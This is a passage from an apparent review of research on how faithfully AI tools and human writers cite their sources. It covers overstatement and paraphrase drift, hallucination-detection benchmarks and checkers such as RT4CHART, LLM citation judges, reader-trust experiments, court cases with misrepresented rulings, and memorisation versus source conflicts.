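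Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and one claim chosen by one researcher can't show how common such distortions are. But Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in an unrelated field in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*. They traced two figures, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals, through 3,693 documents. About 40% of the citation paths for the first figure and 30% for the second ended in a document that didn't contain the figure. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the figures provided original data.

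Some authors also changed the meaning of the 70% figure by citing sources on water withdrawal for claims about consumption, or the reverse. Water that farmers withdraw can flow back into rivers and be used again, but water that crops consume is no longer available, so this paraphrase drift matters to anyone planning a water supply.

A hedged or approximate figure became a firm one in 9% of the paths, and a firm figure became less certain in about 8%. Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested leaned more heavily towards certainty. However, the irrigation result concerns only two statistics and may not hold for other kinds of claim.

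Chen and colleagues looked for chains like these using 13 million pairs of sentences from citing and cited papers. A trained model scored how closely each pair matched, from 1 to 5. Citations were less faithful when authors cited both the original paper and an intermediary that had cited it, and even less faithful when the intermediary's own citation was unfaithful.

The score is too coarse to count overstatements. In one pair that Chen and colleagues present as highly faithful, with a score of 4.1, the citing paper says that exposure to music and speech before birth "might prevent" autistic traits. The sentence in the cited study reports only an association.

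### Are people more accurate than AI tools?

The 16.9% error rate for medical authors and the 30.6% failure rate for AI tools in *Verified Misguidance* both concern single claims checked against single sources. But the figures differ in several other ways, so they don't show that AI tools are about half as reliable as medical authors.

| | Studies of medical quotations | Audits of AI search tools |
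|---|---|---|
| Writers | Researchers, usually writing for peer-reviewed journals | Models answering a question on demand |
| Sources | Mostly research papers | Mostly web pages |
| Checkers | People, often two working independently | Usually another model |
| Small factual slips | Count as minor errors | May pass if the main claim is sound |
| Citing a review for someone else's finding | Often counts as an error | Passes if the review supports the claim |

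Without minor and secondary errors, the rate for medical authors is about 8%, which makes the AI tools look worse by comparison. But an automatic judge can inflate the AI tools' error rates by rejecting sound citations, for instance when it was given only part of a page. The figures for press releases are also hard to use, because they are based on the strongest statements in each document rather than on every claim.

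A fair comparison between people and models would give both the same task and check their work in the same way. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this. A system called WikiCrow searched the scientific literature and wrote articles about 240 human genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. Experts then graded statements from both sets of articles without knowing which set each statement came from.

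| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements graded, after exclusions | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

WikiCrow's advantage came mainly from fewer "reasoning issues" (12 against 26), which are statements that contradict their sources, go too far beyond them or have no support in them. The difference in misplaced or overly broad citations (10 against 16) could have been due to chance.

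The result shows that an AI system can cite more accurately than people do, at least on this subject, but not that AI search tools in general do. Skarlinski and colleagues built WikiCrow themselves and designed it for scientific literature, and each article took about eight minutes and cost about $4.48. Wikipedia is also a modest standard, because its articles have many volunteer authors and one editor can change a sentence without checking the reference another editor attached.

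*AutoSurvey* (2024) and *SurveyX* (2025) describe systems that write academic surveys, and both papers compare the systems' citation recall and precision with those of surveys written by human specialists. AutoSurvey came close to the human scores on both measures. SurveyX's recall of 85.2% was close to the human score, and its precision of 78.1% was slightly higher than the human score. These scores don't count overstatements separately.

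People did better than models at rewording a given text in the studies by Peters and Chin-Yee and by Belem and colleagues. A system can therefore be better than Wikipedia at finding support for its statements, even though models are still worse than skilled writers at preserving a source's caution.

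## Can annotators and automatic checkers detect these errors?

Annotators and automatic checkers both miss many of these errors. When people rechecked one set of answers that annotators had already reviewed, they found ten times as many errors. Automatic checkers can find most faulty answers, but they also flag many sound ones, and they often miss cases where an answer leaves out a hedge that was in the source.

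### What the first annotators missed

Niu and colleagues' RAGTruth is a standard test for automatic checkers, built from answers in which annotators marked the faulty passages. Yu and colleagues report that a later project, RAGTruth++, had two annotators independently review 408 of the answers and summaries, and the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. If the original 86 are among the 865, a checker that flagged exactly those 865 passages would have had a precision of only 10% on the old labels, because the other 90% would have counted as false alarms.

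Yu and colleagues then re-annotated a larger set, the 2,675 answers in RAGTruth's test portion, to create RAGTruth-Enhance. They first ran every answer through a language model and kept the original label if the model's output matched it. Two of the paper's authors independently reviewed the other 1,546 answers and discussed any differences. They marked 3,540 more faulty passages and found at least one error in 676 answers that had originally been labeled error-free.

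| Type of error | New passages | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 | 38.6% | The "easiest" place to enter Syria becomes a "common route" |
| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 | 25.4% | 95 passengers and 5 crew become 100 passengers and 5 crew |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.5% | A fraternity that would have to prove damages in court becomes one that cannot prove any |
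| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 | 8.1% | A plaintiff called "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 | 10.3% | |

Generalisations and inferences make up 56% of the new passages, so the first annotators seem to have missed a lot of overstatement and drift. The "prior knowledge" label is less certain, because comparing two texts can't show where a word came from. Memory is a likely source for "John Doe", since it is the usual placeholder name.

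The main weakness of this method is that a model chose which cases people would review, so any error that both the model and the first annotators missed stayed unmarked. Yu and colleagues checked 70 of the 1,129 unreviewed answers and found the labels more than 98% accurate, which means at most one mistake. But with a sample this small, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%, or some 90 answers. The reviewers had also developed a checker that they later tested against these labels, so they may have judged claims by much the same standard as their checker.

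### Where does an error begin and end?

Annotators who notice the same error may mark different words. Belikova and Rykov studied this in October 2026 using the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a set of AI outputs that keeps each annotator's marks separate. The English part has 154 outputs, with about 11 annotators for each. They compared 6,280 pairs of annotators who had both marked something but had not marked exactly the same text. In 22.3% of these pairs, one annotator's marks lay inside the other's.

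Suppose an answer states that calvorin "prevents migraines" when the source's wording is only "may prevent". One annotator might mark "prevents" as the error, and another might mark "prevents migraines". If an automatic checker marks the same words as one of them, its score depends on the scoring rule.

| Scoring rule | Checker marks "prevents"; reference is "prevents migraines" | Checker marks "prevents migraines"; reference is "prevents" |
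|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Character F1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1 | 0 |

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). In the first column, all 8 characters the checker marked are in the reference (*P* = 1), but the reference has 18 characters (*R* = 8/18 = 0.44). Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which gives full credit to any mark that lies inside the reference.

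In 376 real cases, one annotator's marks lay entirely inside the combined marks of the others. These cases averaged 0.03 for exact match, 0.61 for character F1 and 1.00 for Span Coverage F1. Span Coverage F1, the new measure, is easy to exploit, as its inventors point out. A checker that marked a single character inside each error would get a perfect score while covering about 3% of the faulty text.

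Belikova and Rykov also scored each annotator as a checker, against the majority view of the others. Annotators averaged 0.65 on character F1 and 0.29 on exact match. A checker with a character F1 of 0.65 might therefore locate errors about as well as a person.

People agree much better when they only have to decide whether one sentence claims more than another. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three annotators compare 478 pairs of sentences that differed by a small edit. Two annotators gave the same answer 90% of the time when the edit was meant to widen the claim's scope, and 89% of the time when it was meant to make the claim firmer, for example by removing a hedge.

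Agreement fell to 40% for edits that added detail without widening the claim. In a related set of 46 padded sentences, one annotator thought that 32 of the additions changed what the sentence claimed, while the other two almost never thought so. Even careful annotators are therefore likely to disagree about some injected details.

### A checker at work

Yu and colleagues built RT4CHART, a checker that works through an answer one claim at a time. They illustrate it with a four-sentence source, paraphrased here.

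1. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity first.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

A user asks about the rules for the free trial, and the AI's answer makes five claims. RT4CHART checks them in four steps.

- **Split.** A language model divides each sentence of the answer into claims that make sense on their own.
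- **Check against chunks.** An LLM judge compares each claim with short, overlapping chunks of the source. The example uses chunks of two sentences, and the real tests used 25. If any chunk contradicts the claim, the provisional label is "contradicted". Otherwise, one supporting chunk is enough for "supported".
- **Check against the whole source.** The judge reads the full text and decides again, using the provisional result only as a hint about where to look.
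- **Combine.** A single contradicted or unsupported claim is enough to flag the answer.

| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Provisional label | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Absent | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Absent | Contradicted | Contradicted |
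| The free trial lasts 14 days | Absent | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Verified new users can extend the free trial once, by 7 days | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The fourth claim depends on sentences 1, 2 and 4, and no single chunk contains all three, so only the third step can confirm it. In the tests, however, the third step more often added flags than removed them. It raised the share of faulty answers that RT4CHART caught in RAGTruth++ from 65.5% to 71.8% but slightly lowered the share of flags that were correct.

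The first step has to preserve hedges and conditions, because losing one can make the checker flag a correct claim or miss an error. Suppose an answer correctly reports that calvorin may prevent migraines in some adults. If the splitter returns "Calvorin prevents migraines in adults", the checker will find an overstatement that isn't in the answer. Now suppose the answer adds that the drug works "within a day", which the source doesn't mention. If the splitter drops those words, the checker will miss the error.

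Yu and colleagues therefore designed the splitting step to keep negations, quantities, times and words such as "may". They also hid the source from the splitter, which might otherwise reword a faulty claim to match the source before the claim reached the judge.

### More errors found, more false alarms

A checker's recall is the share of faulty answers it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The table compares RT4CHART with four other checkers. Vectara is a commercial tool that scores a whole answer, and LettuceDetect is a small model trained to label individual words. MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT check for inconsistencies when the answer is reworded or generated again, and Yu and colleagues had to adapt both to work from a fixed source.

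| Checker | RAGTruth++ precision | RAGTruth++ recall | RAGTruth-Enhance precision | RAGTruth-Enhance recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 80.8% | 98.3% | 66.3% | 99.2% |
| Vectara | 100% | 26.9% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| LettuceDetect | 92.1% | 23.3% | 90.7% | 54.5% |
| MetaQA | 94.1% | 21.6% | 85.3% | 10.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 84.3% | 14.3% | 100% | 16.7% |

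The other checkers are usually right when they flag an answer, but they miss many faulty ones. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, so it may have learned to ignore the kinds of errors that the first annotators overlooked.

RT4CHART's recall of 92.0% on RAGTruth-Enhance may overstate how well it detects errors, since its recall on RAGTruth++ was 71.8%. Only RAGTruth-Enhance includes summaries of structured business data, whose errors RT4CHART finds especially easily. But its recall on the rest of RAGTruth-Enhance was also well above 71.8%, at 89.2% for answers to questions and 82.9% for news summaries. The reason could be that the model that selected cases for review tended to miss the same errors as RT4CHART. The annotators of RAGTruth++ may also have marked subtler errors.

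F1 scores can also make a checker look better than it is when most answers are faulty. *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) reports that 943 of 2,700 test answers had errors under the original labels. RAGTruth-Enhance has 1.68 times as many faulty answers, or about 59% of the total. A program that flagged every answer would therefore have a precision of 59%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of about 0.74. That is slightly better than Vectara's 0.72, though well below RT4CHART's 0.85.

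RT4CHART caught almost every faulty answer when the stronger GLM-4.7 replaced GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model from 2024. Yu and colleagues describe its performance as broadly stable, but on RAGTruth-Enhance it also flagged many more sound answers. The share of sound answers flagged rose from about 37% to about 73%, calculated from the published scores on the assumption that 59% of the answers are faulty.

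Some of these apparent false alarms may be real errors that the re-annotation missed. On RAGTruth++, where people reviewed every answer, the stronger judge lowered precision by less than 4 points. So it is hard to tell how much of the drop on RAGTruth-Enhance comes from the judge and how much from the labels.

Splitting an answer into claims helps mainly with locating errors. When Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to mark the faulty passages in one step, it flagged faulty answers in RAGTruth++ nearly as well as RT4CHART did, with an F1 score of 0.73 compared with 0.78. But its F1 score for identifying the faulty characters within an answer was 0.08, compared with 0.40 for RT4CHART.

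RT4CHART and GPT-4o mini both missed most contradictions. In RAGTruth-Enhance, RT4CHART identified 40.9% of the answers that contradicted their source, and GPT-4o mini on its own identified 27.5%. GPT-4o mini also judged the citations in CiteTrace, so the 1.1% it graded as contradicted may be an underestimate, though it had only a short passage to judge in that audit.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that RT4CHART can treat a hedged source and a firmer restatement as equivalent when both concern the same point. This is a more serious limitation for detecting overstatement, and they don't report how often it happens.

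### Added content and conflicts

In August 2026, Yamada and Arase published a different kind of detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*. It hides one word of the answer at a time, and a small language model searches the source for the word that best fits the gap. If nothing in the source fits well, the detector marks the hidden word as an error.

This works well for content the source lacks. The detector found 76% of the text that RAGTruth labels as evident additions and 83% of the subtle ones, but only 16% of evident conflicts and 18% of subtle conflicts. A claim that conflicts with its source usually has a close match there, because both concern the same thing. In one case, a pharmacists' association opposed laws that would require or prohibit its members' participation in executions. The answer said the association had "urged" laws prohibiting it.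 The detector matched "urged" to "oppose" with a score of 0.79, above its cut-off of 0.68, so it did not flag the word.

Ogasa and Arase reported recall by error type for two other methods. One looks for unusual patterns in a language model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. The other is a version of Llama 3 8B trained to mark errors directly.

| Method | Task | Evident additions | Subtle additions | Evident conflicts | Subtle conflicts |
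|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | Answering questions | 87.6% | 91.2% | 14.0% | None in test |
| Hidden words | Summarising news | 50.1% | 37.7% | 16.6% | 18.3% |
| Attention patterns | Answering questions | 74.4% | 74.1% | 4.0% | None in test |
| Attention patterns | Summarising news | 46.5% | 65.2% | 16.4% | 8.5% |
| Attention patterns | Describing structured data | 50.5% | 29.4% | 64.7% | 7.3% |
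| Trained Llama | Answering questions | 63.8% | 48.7% | 7.8% | None in test |
| Trained Llama | Summarising news | 43.7% | 44.9% | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Trained Llama | Describing structured data | 51.6% | 35.8% | 43.7% | 0% |

In answers and news summaries, all three methods found additions much more easily than conflicts. But in descriptions of businesses based on structured data, the attention method found evident conflicts more easily than additions. Evident conflicts made up about half of the faulty text in these descriptions, compared with 8% in answers, so the trained detectors had more examples to learn from. That can't fully explain the difference, because evident conflicts also made up a third of the faulty text in news summaries, where recall remained low.

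This evidence covers three methods, but it comes from two papers that share an author, Yuki Arase, and use the same dataset with its original labels. The rates therefore reflect only errors that the original annotators noticed.

Those labels are least informative about overstatement and drift, which fit best under "subtle conflict" in RAGTruth's scheme. The detection rates for subtle conflicts in news summaries are all based on the same 339 characters, or about 55 words, and the rates for structured data are based on even less text. These rates are too uncertain to show how often these detectors catch an overstatement.

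### How well do leading models judge citations?

AI judges need to see the source to check a claim reliably. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more powerful Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 human-labelled claims from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines eleven datasets. The judges rejected 43% of the supported claims without the source and 15% with it. Using a more capable judge did not make up for the missing source. In another test, the judges had to quote the faulty parts of an answer. Even with the source, they marked 25% to 57% of the text in error-free answers as wrong.

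Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on citations. They prepared a long report on subjects from beekeeping to black holes and altered about 60% of its claims in 19 ways. For example, they changed the definition of a Taylor series from an infinite sum to a finite one. Six language models then judged whether each of 624 citations supported its claim, and a person reviewed all the results and settled the disagreements.

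The judges' F1 scores for recognising supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, and price did not predict accuracy.

Judges with similar scores could make opposite mistakes. Only about 115 of the 624 citations were accepted in the reviewed labels. The published rates imply the following counts for two of the judges.

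| Judge | F1 | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | About 54 of 115 | About 12 of 509 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | About 21 of 115 | About 71 of 509 |

GPT-OSS-120B's main fault was rejecting good citations, which Leung, Lumer and colleagues conclude is true of the judges in general. But GPT-5.4-mini accepted more than three bad citations for each good one it rejected. An audit that used GPT-OSS-120B would probably overestimate how often an AI tool misreports its sources, while one that used GPT-5.4-mini could underestimate it.

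For each of the 19 types of alteration, the judges rejected at least about 86% of the altered claims on average. Two of the types were overgeneralisation and exaggeration, but the high rejection rates may not mean that judges are good at catching overstatement. Many of the altered claims contradicted general knowledge, and a judge that knows what a Taylor series is can reject a false definition of it without consulting the source. A strict judge will also catch most planted errors simply because it rejects most claims.

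### Do judges notice a missing "may"?

A fairer test of overstatement changes a claim as little as possible and checks whether the verdict changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues did this with seven small and medium-sized models. They made small edits to strengthen scientific claims and kept only the edits that most of their annotators agreed had done so. They also made harmless edits, such as changing the word order, format or formality.

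Each judge scored how well the claim in each original and edited sentence matched its evidence. The researchers then set each judge's pass mark so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. The table shows how often the other edits changed the verdict, with calvorin examples in place of the real ones.

| Edit | Example | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | "some adults" becomes "all adults" | 44.5% |
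| Related subject added | "migraines" becomes "migraines and other headaches" | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | "when taken daily" disappears | 37.9% |
| Single result made general | "prevented" becomes "prevents" | 35.8% |
| Wider population | "women" becomes "adults" | 29.9% |
| Emphasis added | "reduces" becomes "substantially reduces" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | "may prevent" becomes "prevents" | 21.0% |

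The judges responded to overstatement but usually missed it. Strengthening a claim changed the verdict in 9% of cases for Llama 4 Scout, the least sensitive judge, and 56% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive, while harmless edits changed it in 3% to 8% of cases. All seven judges were better at detecting that a claim covered more than that it was more certain or emphatic. A more lenient limit on harmless changes would have let them catch more overstatements but would also have produced more false alarms.

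The paper's abstract also offers this difference as an explanation for Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that asking a model to be accurate can increase overgeneralisation. But Chen, Chen and colleagues had not tested this explanation experimentally.

The study did not include the leading models, which may well do better. Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to show whether they do if they record only whether a claim is faithful. In one part of *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about a given text, "overreaching" claims made up 34.4% of the errors, and a single yes-or-no score would not show whether a checker had caught them. *RIGOURATE* instead has checkers find the relevant evidence in a paper and score how far the claim goes beyond it.

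A judge can also agree closely with people and still be poor at spotting overstatement. Zhang and colleagues' main judge for clinical answers, DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed with two human annotators on a sample of 70 claims (kappa 0.86 and 0.81) about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.85). But the judge labelled only 6% of all claims as overstated, so the sample would contain few overstated claims unless the researchers had deliberately included more.

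DeepSeek V4 Flash was also one of the seven judges that Chen, Chen and colleagues tested. It changed its verdict for 36% of the edits that widened a claim and 14% of those that made it firmer. The two tasks differ, so these rates can't be used to correct the 6% figure, but they suggest it is too low.

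## Do readers notice when a source does not support a claim?

Readers usually have to open a cited page to find out that an answer misreports it, and most don't open it. In an experiment with 303 people, participants pointed at a citation for fewer than one answer in ten, yet they trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Outside experiments, most of the documented misreporting was found by people who had an unusual reason to check, such as a judge reading a legal brief.

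### Trust without checking

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. They randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations with every answer. Some participants got relevant citations, and others got random ones taken from other people's questions. The citations were numbered, and hovering over a number showed the page's address. Participants then rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 10.

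Even the relevant citations were added after the answer was written. The researchers searched Google for pages related to the answer and attached the top results, but they don't report checking whether those pages supported it. The experiment therefore compares pages on the right subject with pages on the wrong one, which is a much cruder mismatch than an answer that leaves out a source's "may".

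People trusted answers with citations significantly more than answers without, but five citations earned no more trust than one. The effect was small, as the published statistics imply that the number of citations explained about 0.7% of the variation in ratings. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

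According to the paper's abstract, even random citations increased trust, but the main text supports this less clearly. People trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones. The only direct comparison with uncited answers uses answers whose random citations people had checked. These averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not significant.

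Participants pointed at a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did so at least once. Clicking a link with a mouse requires pointing at it, so participants opened cited pages for at most about a tenth of the answers. People who checked also reported less trust. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or seeing the link's address may have lowered their trust. Someone with a medical decision to make might check more often than these participants, who received two dollars to ask whatever they liked.

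### Do people prefer answers with more citations?

Search Arena is a public website where two anonymous AI systems with web search answer the same question side by side, and the user votes for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025. They estimated how features of the answers were related to the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which works like a chess rating. If models A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, the chance that a user prefers A's answer is

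1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + β*x*))

Here *x* is the normalised difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of citations. The coefficient β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The last column below converts each coefficient into A's chance of winning when the two models are equally strong and A's answer is one unit higher on that feature.

| Feature | β | Chance that the user prefers A |
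|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| More citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| More citations that support their claims | 0.285 | 57% |
| More citations that are irrelevant to their claims | 0.273 | 57% |
| More citations that contradict their claims | Not significant | |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues inspected the irrelevant citations and found invented connections, loosely related pages and inferences that subtly departed from the source. Some of these would count as overstatement or drift. There may have been too few contradictions to measure an effect, so the result for them doesn't show that users noticed them.

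These are only correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also be longer or cover more ground, and users may have liked it for that reason. An LLM pipeline judged which citations were relevant, using only about 800 conversations.

Ding and colleagues found no advantage for five citations over one, whereas Search Arena's users preferred answers with more citations. This may be because each of Ding's participants saw only one format, while Search Arena's users saw two answers side by side and could tell which had more citations.

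### Marking the doubtful passages

An interface could show readers where to look. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested this with 12 people in Japan. The researchers generated documents about a fictional company so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, then generated 100 AI answers based on those documents. They planted a contradiction, an unsupported claim or both in 63 of these answers. For each answer, participants had up to five minutes to take a three-question quiz on what the documents said and could open the documents at any time.

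Everyone used four versions of the interface, with 20 answers in each. GPT-5 decided which sentences to mark.

| Interface | Correct quiz answers | Odds of a correct answer, compared with no marks |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 78.1% | |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% | 1.68 times |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% | 2.25 times |
| Different colours and a short explanation | 86.9% | 2.17 times |

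All three kinds of marking helped. Scores were 3.1 points higher when contradicted and unsupported sentences were marked separately than when they shared a single colour, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.17), and people took about 11% longer on the answers they finished in time. Adding explanations brought no measurable further gain.

Participants nevertheless tended to rank interfaces that gave more information as more useful. Some commented that the explanations saved effort or could serve as excerpts from the documents. Participants opened the documents about 9 times per 20 answers with explanations and about 12 times with only the two colours. The evidence for a difference between the interfaces is weak (p = 0.06), but explanations may partly replace the checking they are meant to encourage.

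GPT-5 labelled 96.5% of the sentences correctly, perhaps partly because it had also generated the material, and it found every planted contradiction. Checkers tested on more realistic answers make many more mistakes. To test the effect of wrong labels, Kamei and colleagues deliberately mislabelled half the answers in a further round. Participants got 78.6% of the questions right for those answers and 90.0% for the rest. The two halves used different questions, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. The quiz also measured whether people ended up with the right information, not whether they could recognise an overstatement.

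### Real cases cited for things they don't say

In court, the other side has a reason to read every case cited in a brief, and judges put what they find in writing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*, which collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented or distorted material from AI. It excludes mere allegations by an opponent, although he makes exceptions for some judges' own decisions. It had 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. By November it had passed 2,000, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, and most involved people representing themselves.

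Charlotin distinguishes between fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented material. His entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made invented citations notorious, lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven instances of misrepresented case law. Other entries list only misrepresentations. One of these lists three, in a matter in which a New York court publicly censured a lawyer in November 2025.

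Jukka Ruohonen examined 719 of the database's incidents in *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026). Fabricated citations were the most common type, and misrepresented precedents were also frequent, but he gives no count for either. Burton's personal data project, described in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, gives a rough indication. Burton counted 342 US cases up to October 2025, and 91% of them involved invented cases or citations. In the other 31 or so, every problem was of another kind, such as a false quotation or a misrepresented ruling. Many of the 91% may also include misrepresentation, so the total number of cases with it could be much higher.

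*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a typical misrepresentation. In a 2025 defamation case, *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defence lawyer wrote in a brief that a Pennsylvania ruling, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, emphasised that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The citation leads to a real ruling, but the ruling contains no such opinion.

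Court records probably understate how often AI misdescribes real rulings compared with how often it invents cases. A quick search can expose an invented case, which also points strongly to AI. Lawyers misdescribed real rulings long before chatbots existed, so a judge who finds a misdescription has less reason to suspect AI, and without that suspicion the case won't enter Charlotin's database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) makes the more general point that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught".

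Partial checking can make an error harder to see. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations in a brief but kept the false statements of law. Readers can catch an invented quotation by searching the ruling for its words, but without the quotation marks, they have to compare the statement with the ruling's meaning.

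According to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk caught invented quotations in another lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors, then filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotations that were either absent from the cited rulings or misrepresented them, and fined him $1,000.

Specialised legal tools don't remove the need to check. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, and cites an evaluation in which such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Automatic checking could help courts, but it would also create work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and had it look for errors planted in excerpts from briefs and for other models' misrepresentations of rulings.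 It found 83% of the misrepresentations, but its overall scores imply that about six in ten of its warnings, across all types of error, were false alarms.

### Wikipedia articles that failed verification

Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, tested whether AI-written articles met Wikipedia's verifiability standard and published the results in January 2026 in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. It ran the 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

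They had expected invented sources but found them in only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that they cited real, relevant-looking sources that didn't contain the information. "Failed verification" could cover anything from one bad citation to an entire article. If one bad citation was enough, the two-thirds figure would not be remarkable, because human-written articles often have unsupported statements too. In the Wikipedia articles about genes that Skarlinski and colleagues had experts grade, roughly 29% of cited statements lacked support, so an article with several citations would usually contain at least one failure.

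More strikingly, nearly every cited sentence failed the check in most of the flagged articles. The articles on genes did far better, though the subjects and checkers were different. Wiki Education reports no similar check of its unflagged articles, which would have been the best comparison. It also doesn't say which chatbots its participants used, or whether the chatbots had searched the web or written from memory.

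Most of the edits that staff later removed had looked acceptable at a glance, and staff saw the problems only when they opened the sources. Some university instructors found the same when they tried to verify their students' work. Wiki Education's follow-up, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), describes a new exercise in which participants compare flagged text from past participants with its sources. Wiki Education also says it has no good way to tell how much AI-written text Pangram misses.

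### An author who knew the paper

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper, and Claude wrote in its summary that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth knew this was wrong because he had co-written the paper. It was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change from workshops in Manchester and Bristol, and it did not test memory or contain the figure. Illingworth (2026) writes in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that he could not have spotted the error from the summary alone if someone else had written the paper.

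This is one anecdote, and Illingworth doesn't mention whether he gave Claude the paper's text or only its title. He says newer models do much better in his own use. He now mostly sees overclaiming, such as a correlation reported as a cause, and he worries that people look less carefully as mistakes become rarer. He says it takes about two minutes to open a source and check a figure.

An author can skip even that step because he already knows what his paper contains. Expertise in the subject doesn't give a reader that knowledge. A psychologist who studies memory might have found the 27% believable, since a study of poetry could have produced such a result.

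## What causes these errors, and what reduces them?

Of the three errors, details drawn from memory have the best-understood cause and the most thoroughly tested remedies. Several methods make models follow the cited source more often, but they need extra computation or introduce new mistakes. Overstatement and paraphrase drift are harder to reduce, partly because remedies would depend on checkers that often miss these errors.

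### Memory against the page

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Faithfulness-QA* that this training treats every word alike, whether it comes from the text the model is reading or from memory. It therefore doesn't teach the model which source to follow when the two disagree.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, found a way to measure which one does. They took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name, date or number. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered that it had fought Germany. The researchers considered only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

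ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 60 times and some other answer 20 times, the ratio is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%.

These models were far weaker than today's, but three of the findings help to explain later results.

- **Size:** On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest.
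- **Familiarity:** One model had a ratio of 29.5% on its training questions and 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers.
- **Quality of retrieval:** Models trained with less relevant passages relied more on memory. A model that often meets useless passages in training learns to manage without them.

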